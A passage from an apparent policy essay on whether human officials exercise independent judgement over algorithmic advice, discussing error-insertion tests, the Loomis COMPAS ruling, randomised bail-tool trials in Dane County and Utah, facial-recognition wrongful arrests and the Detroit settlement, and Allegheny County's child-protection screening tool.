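A deployer can also test whether its staff catch mistakes by inserting errors into the system's advice on closed files, where nobody's liberty or treatment depends on the result. For example, one file might have a score based on someone else's convictions. An official then works through the files with her usual time and information, and the deployer counts how many errors she finds.

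Suppose a reviewer is given 20 files, each with an inserted error, and catches none of the errors. If her true catch rate is *p*, the chance that she would miss all 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. So 20 files are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that she catches fewer than about one error in seven.

Twenty errors are not enough to show that her checking works well. If she caught 10 of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 27 and 73 per cent. Even catching all 20 would show only that her rate was above about 86 per cent. These figures hold only if each error is a separate test of her attention. Twenty files with the same wrong postcode would be closer to one test repeated twenty times.

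The choice of errors matters at least as much as the number. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise, from random ones with no pattern she could detect. If nothing in the file reveals an error, her failure to notice it shows what the file lacks rather than how well she checked it. The most important finding can be that even a skilled colleague with unlimited time couldn't find the errors. In that case, the deployer has given its staff no means of checking the advice, and it should not blame them for missing mistakes.

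The official should also see plenty of files with sound advice. Otherwise she could catch every error by rejecting everything, and a batch in which half of the advice is wrong would make her far more suspicious than usual. An outside body should choose the errors where possible, because a deployer that wants to pass could insert only obvious ones.

### Testing for fear

Testing a judge on closed files avoids risk to the public, but it also removes the penalty for disagreeing with the system. A judge who worries about her superior has no such worry in a test, particularly an anonymous one, so she may do well in it and still follow a doubtful score in a real case. A good result therefore shows that she can judge independently, but doesn't show that she is free to do so at work.

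Comparing an official's test results with her live work could help explain why she lets errors through. Suppose she catches 15 of 20 errors inserted as a test but hardly ever overrides the system in real cases, and a later audit finds similar errors that she let through. She evidently has the skill to find them. If she had the same time and information in both settings, fear of the consequences of overriding the system is a likely explanation, although she may have tried harder during the test.

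A deployer could test for fear more directly with the method used for random display. For a random half of its cases, it could stop reporting individual overrides to managers, while an independent reviewer watches for dangerous mistakes. If staff override the system more often when managers can't see the overrides, being watched affects their decisions. The test works only if staff believe the promise of confidentiality. Recording officials' first views would also help, because an official who abandons her own view mainly when her manager can see the result is behaving like the judge in version C.

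### Testing for legal compliance

Legislators have required effective human oversight without settling how to test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors might test compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They might use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained, has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. Or they might run studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period, and measure whether the overseers detect faulty outputs and override them correctly.

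Checklists are easy to use, but an organisation could satisfy every item and still have overseers who catch no mistakes. The doctors in Pakistan who followed ChatGPT's mistakes would have passed the item on training. Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need people who know how to design experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, since new software or a change of staff could invalidate earlier results.

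Some requirements are hard to test by either method. An auditor who inserts a wrong criminal record knows that it is wrong, but people disagree about what makes a set of hiring recommendations unfair. No set can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available.

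They suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test when its results aren't clear enough. That would save money, but it could miss the organisations that most need testing, because those may have complete paperwork and an override rate near zero, which make their checklists look perfectly clear. It would be better to base the requirement on the stakes, so that a court or hospital has to run at least a small test with inserted errors whatever its checklist shows. A test of twenty files would cost little, and it could reveal that nobody had really been checking a year's decisions.

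*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, only contracts are likely to settle whether a human has real power to step in. A hospital or court buying a system could therefore write these tests into the contract, including the right to hide the advice in some cases and to insert errors. It would still have to test the working conditions it is responsible for.

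| Test | Could she judge independently? | Could she disagree without penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy measure | Unclear: copying and skilled agreement both score low, and a coin toss scores 1 | Unclear: fear and conviction look the same |
| Single-event measures | Partly: they show how much her own information should have counted | Only if the inquiry works out separately what disagreeing would have cost her |
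| Override rate | No: random overrides count as much as good ones | Unclear: a low rate may reflect fear, workload or a good system |
| First view recorded before the advice | Yes, if her first answers are accurate without the system | Partly: it shows that she gave up her view, but not why |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Yes, where there is a correct answer and she does better than guessing | No, unless compared with and without a manager watching |
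| Advice shown at random | Partly: it shows how she decides without the advice, but not how well | No: it shows that the advice changed decisions, but not why |
| Errors inserted in closed files | Yes, for errors that the file allows her to find | No, but a gap between the test and live work is a warning sign |
| Overrides hidden from managers at random | No | Yes, if staff believe the promise of confidentiality |
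| Checklist | Only that she has had training and has access to information | Only that she has formal authority |

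## Sentencing and bail

American judges have used risk scores at sentencing and bail hearings for years. A court that wanted to test its own judges' independence could draw on a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling about what a judge must say about a score, and on randomised trials that researchers have run in working courts. Many of these scores are simpler than machine learning, and some are little more than a points total for a defendant's age and criminal record, but a judge who sees one is in the same position as anyone else who receives advice.

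### The Loomis case

In early 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part in the shooting but admitted driving the car later that evening. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the rest, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to take them into account.

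The state's Department of Corrections prepared a background report on Loomis and attached an assessment from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview with him to rate, from one to ten, his risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general, and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

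The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge, Scott Horne, to use them in choosing a sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half years.

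Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret method, that the score described a group and not him, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. Horne refused. He said he had used COMPAS to corroborate what the other factors already suggested, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentencing judge's decision without dissent. It held that the risk score had not determined the sentence, because other factors independently supported it. Under the ruling, a judge may treat a score as one relevant factor, for instance in considering whether someone can live safely under supervision, but the score may not settle that question. The judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long,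 and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

In practice, it is hard to tell a relevant factor from a determinative one. Horne gave the score as one of his reasons for ruling out probation, which meant a prison sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the distinction by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This does not help outsiders much, because a judge can give the same explanation in court in either case.

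The justices had a better answer on secrecy, which was that Loomis could check the accuracy of the 21 questions and answers about his past in his COMPAS report, including his 12 arrests. A list like this would have exposed the mistake in the burglary case. But neither Loomis nor Horne could find out how much each answer counted, because Northpointe treats that as a trade secret.

### Would the sentence have been the same?

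Horne may well have been right about the sentence. Loomis's own lawyer told the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he would not have challenged it if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Horne said that he had enough other evidence to reach his own view and that the score made no difference. The transcript supports the first claim, since he discussed the offence, Loomis's history and the need to protect the public. But the only evidence for the second is his own statement, which he made after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

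A judge who has the file and has heard both sides can fairly be held responsible for a sentence even if a score influenced it, so the first claim matters more for blame. Loomis wants to know whether he would have received fewer years, so the second matters more to him.

A list of other factors can't establish the second claim. The same factors might support a sentence of nine or twelve years as well as eleven, so they don't explain why the judge chose a particular number. They also overlapped with the score, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which Horne had already counted against Loomis. If he then treated the score as confirmation, he was partly counting the same arrests twice.

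Experiments on *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, give another reason for doubt. In a 2006 study by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German legal professionals read a file about a shoplifter and then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. People who threw a three chose about five months' probation on average, and those who threw a nine chose about eight.

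The participants knew that the number came from dice. A risk score contains some information, so a judge has more reason to pay attention to it and will find it harder to tell how much of its influence was reasonable. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real court, because the defendant was fictional and a risk score, such as eight out of ten, doesn't suggest a number of months.

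Horne's statement is weak evidence about what influenced him. The best evidence that he could judge independently is what he said about Loomis at the original hearing, before he had any reason to defend his use of the score.

### Written cautions and recorded reasoning

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required written cautions in every background report that contains a COMPAS assessment. They tell the judge that:

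- the developer keeps its method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on a Wisconsin population;
- the developer designed it for decisions by the Department of Corrections, not for sentencing.

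Horne had not seen these cautions when he sentenced Loomis. The justices decided this did not matter, because he had given the score little or no weight.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that the cautions will have little effect. They encourage judges to be sceptical without telling them how sceptical to be. The caution on race mentions only "questions", although journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe disputes their analysis. Most judges also can't evaluate the tool themselves, and the justice system encourages them to use it. Some states require risk assessment at sentencing, and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, endorses it.

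The complaint that the cautions give no guidance on how far to discount a score seems especially strong. The warnings that helped doctors in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues rated each recommendation separately. The Wisconsin cautions are the same for every defendant, so a judge can't use them to tell a sound score from a faulty one. They might make her slightly distrust every score, including accurate ones.

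Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in *Loomis* but would have required a judge who considers a score to put on record "a meaningful process of reasoning" about the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She also admitted that her own court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

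Her proposal improves on the cautions because it makes the judge produce something that others can examine. But if the state's highest court couldn't understand the tool even with full briefing and oral argument, a busy trial judge is unlikely to assess its strengths and weaknesses well. The judge might simply copy a standard paragraph about them. It would be more useful for the judge to explain how she dealt with the defendant's score: which of its inputs she checked, what she knew about the defendant that the tool did not take into account, and whether the opposite score would have changed her mind.

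### Virginia's judges and young defendants

*Loomis* is now ten years old, and some of the field evidence concerns even earlier reforms. Virginia introduced risk assessment for some felony sentences in the early 2000s. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges there changed their sentences in response to the scores. The study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

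In an earlier version of the paper, circulated in 2019, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They regularly showed leniency to young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk because young people reoffend more often.

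Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence despite a high score may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think he deserves less punishment. Many of these departures look like mistakes if we judge them only by how well they predict reoffending. But the pattern is evidence that judges were applying a standard of their own, which is part of what independent judgement requires. It doesn't show that they examined each young defendant's case, since a judge could apply the same reduction to everyone under 21.

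The findings also show that we can tell little about a tool's effects from the fact that it was adopted. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of risk assessment depend crucially on how judges use it.

### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a tool for decisions about defendants awaiting trial. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to estimate three risks: that he will miss a court date, that police will arrest him for a new crime, and that the new crime will be violent. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation to release him without cash bail or to impose stricter conditions.

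Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge saw the PSA only for certain numbers, which made the assignment essentially random. The judges had some information the tool did not supply. They had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and a defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

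In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges made the decision recommended by the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about 70 per cent of cases when they did not see it, and 5.6 percentage points more often when they did. The PSA mainly affected which defendants had to pay cash bail. The proportion who had to pay hardly changed, at about 25 per cent without the PSA and 26 per cent with it.

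On Douer and Meyer's entropy measure, the judges' share of responsibility was about 0.83 when they saw the PSA and 0.91 when they did not. The second figure is below 1 even though the tool could not have influenced judges who did not see it, so only the difference, about 0.08, reflects the effect of showing the advice.

The researchers testing whether the PSA improved decisions faced the *selective labels problem*. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved without it. Random assignment offers a way around this. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants without bail when the score is hidden, and 560 of them stay out of trouble. When the score is shown, judges release 700 of another 1,000, and 580 stay out of trouble. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail, even though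 nobody knows that number. Since 20 more of these people were released in the second group, about 20 fewer must have been required to pay bail unnecessarily.

In the real trial, however, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of wrong decisions or in how well judges overrode the tool. They also estimated that following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed, especially for non-white defendants. Because no court relied on the tool alone, the researchers could only calculate a range for each difference. For violent crime, the judges did better even if one counted an unnecessary bail order as only about a third as bad as a missed offender.

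The researchers then gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and prompted it to decide each case. Its decisions were also harsher than the judges', and less accurate. This is a rare test of a language model against real bail decisions, but Llama 3 is now an old model, and it received only a list of facts about each defendant, without the police officer's account or anything from a lawyer. The result is a reason to test a newer model before a court relies on it, but it doesn't show that every such model would do worse than a judge.

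The trial's design might also have affected its results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design can change the effect it measures. For example, a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may learn what kind of defendant the tool rates as dangerous and apply that knowledge when the score is hidden. Her decisions in the two halves would then look more alike than they should.

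Dane County ended the random assignment before it had the final results. The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 2020 the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), the results were presented four years later. By showing the score in every case, the county gave up its best means of measuring how the score affected its judges.

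### A larger trial in Utah

A newer trial covers more cases and has different results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges again saw the PSA only in randomly selected cases. There was no hearing, and the judges heard nothing from the defendant or his lawyer. They decided from the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they chose to look up, so they had less independent information than the judges in Dane County.

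| Trial and recommendation | Released without cash bail, PSA hidden | Released without cash bail, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, tool recommends release | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, tool recommends cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah, tool recommends release | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, tool does not recommend release | 15% | 16% |

The percentages were calculated from the counts and proportions that the two research teams published. When judges disagreed with the tool, those in Dane County were usually more lenient than the tool and those in Utah were usually harsher. In Utah, seeing the PSA led judges to release more of the defendants the tool recommended releasing, but made almost no difference for other defendants. Even after seeing the PSA, judges required bail or detention for most of the people the tool would have released.

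Imai and colleagues also argue that a judge needs to know what difference bail would make to a defendant's behaviour, whereas a risk score predicts only what he will do if released. Two defendants may have the same 40 per cent chance of a new arrest, yet bail might lower that chance for only one of them. Bail could even make a defendant more likely to commit a crime, for instance if he lost his job while in jail. The researchers propose a "triage score" that would take these effects into account, but they have not built one.

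The framework lets users decide how much weight to give to a new crime, to bail itself and to unnecessary detention. Decisions made with the PSA are generally better if users put a heavy weight on avoiding cash bail, as we would expect when the tool makes judges more lenient. Under other values, the data don't show which decisions were better. So a court can't tell whether a score improves its judges' decisions until it has decided what those decisions should achieve.

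### Should courts use predictive tools at all?

Some economists argue that a well-designed tool would do better than most judges. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. In their simulations, using the model could have reduced crime by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people before trial, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

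Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happened when bail judges overrode a tool. Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others, so studies of this kind can use the lenient judges' cases to help to estimate how the defendants whom strict judges detained would have behaved. In this study, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked.

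A judge whose overrides are no better than random may be free to disagree with the score, but she can't use her own view to test it. However, applying the 90 per cent figure to every court would be unwise. In Dane County the tool did worse than the judges, and such results depend on the tool, the information available to the judge and which mistakes the researchers count. Stevenson and Doleac warn that studies may overestimate judges' prediction errors when judges have aims other than prediction, such as mercy towards the young.

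Others want to exclude prediction altogether. In England and Wales, the Leveson review of the criminal courts took the view in February 2026 that predictive tools should not be used in such decisions. India's draft rules would ban risk scoring in its courts. The Harvard Law Review comment proposes more narrowly that courts exclude tools with secret methods or limit their use until more studies are available.

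Excluding a score makes the judge's responsibility clearer, since she can't blame the score for her decision. But a judge who refuses bail because a man seems dangerous is still making a prediction, based on his record, his manner and her experience, and nobody has measured how often she is right. If Kleinberg and colleagues are even partly correct, some defendants would spend months in jail because scores were banned.

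The case for banning risk scores is stronger at sentencing than at bail. Bail decisions depend largely on whether a defendant will return to court and avoid committing crimes in the meantime, which researchers can measure, however imperfectly. A sentence also has to reflect how much punishment the offender deserves, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that COMPAS was not designed to determine that. A court could reasonably exclude the scores when setting the length of a sentence and still test them at bail hearings.

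If a court found that a tool clearly made better bail decisions than its judges, it could adopt a rule that people with low risk scores be released unless the prosecutor gives a specific reason to hold them. The people who adopted the rule, rather than each judge, would then have to defend it.

### What a judge risks by disagreeing

Judges have better protection than most people who receive a system's advice. US federal judges hold office for life, and no manager can dismiss an English judge for departing from a score. Appeal courts also generally respect a trial judge's discretion. In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Rejecting a system's advice usually takes more paperwork than following it, but under the *Loomis* rules only a judge who uses a score must give an extra explanation, of what else supports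 the sentence.

But Wisconsin, like many other states, elects its judges, and voters see only one kind of mistake. If a judge releases a man who then kills someone, the victim's family, the newspapers and her next opponent will all know, but nobody will find out if she detains a man who would have gone back to work. The selective labels problem therefore distorts judges' incentives as well as researchers' data.

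A high score makes this worse, because if she releases the man, her critics can point to a written warning that she ignored. Suppose she expects blame for a release that goes wrong to be nine times as bad for her as blame for an unnecessary detention. By the same arithmetic as for the nurse with a sepsis alert, releasing him is safer for her only if she is more than 90 per cent sure he will stay out of trouble.

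A low score can have the opposite effect, because it gives her something to point to if the release goes wrong. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed American judges about pretrial scores and found that they used the scores selectively, sometimes to get through cases quickly and sometimes to deflect blame for their decisions. Interviews can't show how often this happens, and judges may be reluctant to admit that publicity affects them.

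The Utah results fit this account, since judges released more people when the tool recommended release and hardly any more when it did not. They also fit a simpler explanation, that seeing the PSA persuaded judges that some defendants were safer than they had thought. In Dane County, judges released 57 per cent of the people the tool advised against releasing when they could not see its advice, and 48 per cent when they could. That drop could also reflect either persuasion or fear.

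Total override rates don't show these differences. The Utah judges who saw the PSA departed from it in about half of all cases, but about nine in ten of those departures were harsher than the tool's advice, which is usually safer for a judge's reputation. The high total is therefore not enough to conclude that they felt entirely free to disagree. A court that wants to know whether its judges are free to disagree should look separately at how often they release people whom the tool rates as dangerous.

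### What a court would have to record

For a single case, a court could record four things that bear on whether the judge could judge independently. The first is everything she had in front of her, including the score's inputs. The Utah judiciary gave researchers this material, so a court with electronic files can evidently collect it. Collecting it takes little time but raises privacy problems, because the files name victims and witnesses and contain unproven allegations. The court could keep the full version for appeals and give researchers a version without names.

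The second is the judge's provisional decision, made before she sees the score. Horne said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the COMPAS assessment. If he had written down a sentence before opening it, Loomis could have checked that claim. An entry of eleven years would have supported Horne, while an entry of eight would have given Loomis a strong reason to appeal. At two minutes a case, a court with 2,000 bail hearings a year would spend about 67 hours on these entries. Requiring them in only a random fifth of cases would reduce that to about 13 hours, but defendants in the other cases would have no entry to examine.

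Recording provisional decisions also creates a risk to judicial independence. Judges are supposed to change their minds when they learn something new, but a losing party could cite any change as evidence that the score had an improper effect. Judges would soon learn to keep their entries vague. The court could reduce this risk by sealing the entries and letting only an appeal court open them, when a defendant gives a specific reason to suspect such an effect.

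The third is how much time the judge had for the case. An electronic system can record this automatically, but court managers might use it to rank judges by speed, which would create the time pressure that the record is meant to reveal. The fourth is a short statement of how the judge dealt with the score, whether or not she followed it.

These records would usually show whether the judge had the means to check the score, but not whether she was afraid to reject it. The court can also record whether anyone reports her departures from the score to her superiors, and whether her assignments or promotion depend on them. It has to compare many cases to detect a fear of headlines or voters.

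| Measure across the caseload | What it could reveal | Time | Privacy | Judicial independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score at random | How far the score changes decisions | Very little | Low risk if the court publishes only totals | Someone else decides what information the judge sees |
| Counting lenient and harsh departures separately | Whether judges avoid the departures that could bring them blame | Very little | Low risk if the court publishes only totals | High risk if it names judges |
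| Comparing departures at different distances from an election | Whether judges become more cautious when voters are about to judge them | Little, but it takes years | Low risk | High risk if opponents can get figures for one judge |
| Inserting errors in closed files | Whether judges can find a faulty score | Perhaps half a day a year for each judge | The court must remove names | High risk if results affect promotion |

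None of these measures proves fear on its own. But if lenient departures become less common before elections and not at other times, persuasion by the scores probably isn't the reason, because the scores are no more convincing in an election year. A court would still have to check that the mix of cases had not changed.

The results would be more reliable for the court as a whole than for any one judge. In Dane County, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points across 1,891 cases, so the rise was unlikely to be chance. For one judge with 300 similar cases, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the same rise could easily be chance. Publishing figures for individual judges would therefore expose them to public attack over numbers that are mostly noise. A court should publish totals for the whole court and give each judge her own figures in private.

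## Police identification, child protection and personal advice from chatbots

A sentencing judge can usually compare a risk score with the case file and what they hear in court. A detective who gets a name from facial recognition software may have no other evidence connecting that person to the crime, and has to look for it. Child-protection workers can see hundreds of records about a family but have only minutes to decide whether to investigate. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband knows far more about her marriage than the chatbot does, but she hasn't been trained to judge such advice and has no employer to train her.

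### From a face match to an arrest

Police use facial recognition to identify someone in a picture, often a frame from a security camera. The software compares the face with a database of photographs, such as mugshots, and returns the most similar ones. An examiner chooses a candidate and passes the name to a detective. The detective may then show a witness that person's photograph among several others, and ask for an arrest warrant if the witness picks it out.

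Police departments often tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. A lead is a reason to investigate someone, which is less than the "probable cause" that US police need for an arrest. Calling a match a lead changes nothing if the detective doesn't look for separate evidence.

In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, alleging that the department's policy already treated face recognition matches only as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects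 US officials from many lawsuits. The case continues, and Osorio still has to prove his allegations.

In April 2025, a man in Florida bought a car in a car park and then learned that it was stolen. Facial recognition software rated Jalil Richardson an 85 per cent match for the seller. That score measures facial similarity, not the chance that Richardson was the seller. He lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he had been at work. He spent 86 days in jail and told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denied that the match was the deciding factor. But the only other step anyone has identified was a photo lineup that investigators showed to the buyer and his brother.

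A lineup may not provide separate evidence from the software's match, even though a human witness makes the choice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is suing over another arrest that followed a search by the same sheriff's office, explains that the software looks for people who resemble the culprit, so an innocent candidate will resemble him too. Police then choose the other photographs for their similarity to the candidate rather than to the culprit, so the candidate may well look the most like the culprit.

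Suppose a software match has an even chance of being right, and witnesses pick out the real culprit 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. If a witness picks the suspect, the chance that he is guilty rises to about 86 per cent. But if an innocent suspect would look so much like the culprit that witnesses would pick him half the time, the chance rises only to about 55 per cent. These rates are invented, but a witness's choice is much weaker evidence when software has already selected the suspect for his looks.

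Police in Fargo, North Dakota, made a similar mistake without a lineup. Software matched Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, to video of a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw money. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge seems to have checked the match only against her social media accounts and driving licence photograph. He was checking whether she looked like the woman in the video, which was why the software had chosen her. She spent months in jail before her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. In September, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reported that she had sued, alleging that the police had no corroborating evidence.

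In Reno, Nevada, a police officer had good evidence that a facial recognition match was wrong. A casino's software identified Jason Killinger in 2023 as a man the casino had banned, but Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The rookie officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. The officer said he suspected Killinger of conspiring with staff at the state's motor vehicle department. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the department had no policy on the technology, and the officer took "full responsibility" when he testified in January 2026.

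The officer deserves some blame, because he explained away documents that he could have checked. But he also asked for guidance and received an order, and a rookie takes a risk by refusing one. The sergeant also knew about the conflicting documents and had more authority to let Killinger go. Although the officer accepted full responsibility, the sergeant still shares it, as does the city, which had left its officers without training.

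By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of false facial recognition matches. These are only the cases that became public, so we can't use them to work out how often matches are wrong. An error rate also depends on what we count. According to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, police in Western Australia reported scanning more than 905,000 faces during a trial and getting 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The errors were 0.0009 per cent of the faces scanned but nearly 4 per cent of the alerts, and the rate per alert is the one an officer needs when deciding whether to stop someone.

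### The Detroit settlement

Robert Williams sued Detroit in 2021 after a false facial recognition match led police to arrest him for theft. The city had no policy on the technology at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In June 2024 it agreed to pay him $300,000, without admitting liability, and to adopt new rules. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the rules and lets the court enforce them for four years.

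The main rule is that police may not arrest someone or ask for a warrant based only on a match and a lineup; they also need "additional independent reliable evidence". Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match suggests the suspect committed the crime. The lineup must not include an image from the facial recognition search. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.

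Detectives also have to record what they found on a form that lists DNA and fingerprint matches, phone records, social media records and witness statements. Two senior officers must approve the arrest. The city agreed to audit earlier arrests and warrants that followed a match, using records from 2017 onward, and to notify a prosecutor where it found no independent evidence.

Under the settlement, a reviewer can test for independent judgement by setting aside the match and the lineup and asking whether the rest of the file would justify an arrest. The reviewer doesn't have to find out what the detective was thinking. Eurasia Review proposes much the same test for police everywhere. It is easier to apply than any test of a judge's reasoning, because a detective collects evidence that others can inspect.

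The rule has a weakness, though, because it lists eyewitness testimony as an example of other evidence. If a witness describes a tall man with a beard and a scar, the software's candidate may fit the description only because he looks like the culprit. Reviewers should also ask whether an innocent lookalike would be likely to match the evidence too. He would match the description, but usually not the DNA or phone location records.

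The form has no line for evidence that the suspect is innocent. Richardson's time cards and Lipps's bank records already existed when police arrested the two suspects. Detroit's rule would probably have prevented both arrests, since the police seem to have had no evidence except resemblance. But a detective with one weak piece of extra evidence could fill in the form without ever asking where the suspect had been.

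Having more people approve a face match is no substitute for different evidence, because people who compare the same two faces can all be misled by the same likeness. Detroit police told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that they had introduced three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest. In August 2023 the police chief announced further rules after a pregnant woman said that police had wrongly charged her with carjacking. The EU requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the same likeness can mislead both of them.

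Detroit's rules make it easier to reject a match than to act on it. A detective needs two approvals to make an arrest but none to drop the lead, and she can be fired for misusing the technology. A hospital that requires nurses to get permission to dismiss an alert does the reverse. A detective may still feel pressure to solve a case, but the approval rules don't add to it.

The rules apply to one city and allow searches only in cases of violent crime or serious home invasion. A Maryland statute also requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" before police can rely on a match. The ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to make clear that a lineup after a match doesn't count as such evidence. Without that clarification, officers could satisfy the wording of the statute with the kind of lineup that failed Richardson.

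### Screening calls about children

Child-protection hotlines in the United States receive about four million calls a year, and agencies can't investigate them all. An unnecessary investigation can intrude on and frighten a family, while a missed case can end in a child's death. Hotlines in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receive about 15,000 calls a year. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool to help workers choose which families to visit.

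*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how workers used the tool up to the end of 2017. The tool drew on county records about everyone connected with the call, including earlier welfare cases, criminal justice records and behavioural health information. It estimated how likely each child was to enter care and to be the subject of another call. The worker saw the highest score for any child, on a scale from 1 to 20. She also had the caller's account and direct access to the records.

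If any child scored 18 or more for the risk of entering care, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with her supervisor's approval. She needed no approval to investigate a family with a low score. The rule therefore discouraged only disagreements that could leave a child in danger.

That is a sensible precaution. If the supervisor refuses, the worker shouldn't have to answer for the refusal, just as a nurse shouldn't if she needs a doctor's approval to reject an alert and the doctor refuses. If the supervisor agrees and the child comes to harm, the worker and supervisor share responsibility for the decision.

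### What workers did when the scores were wrong

The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong information into the tool. Some database searches returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county allowed researchers to study what had happened, which nobody could ethically have set up as an experiment with real children.

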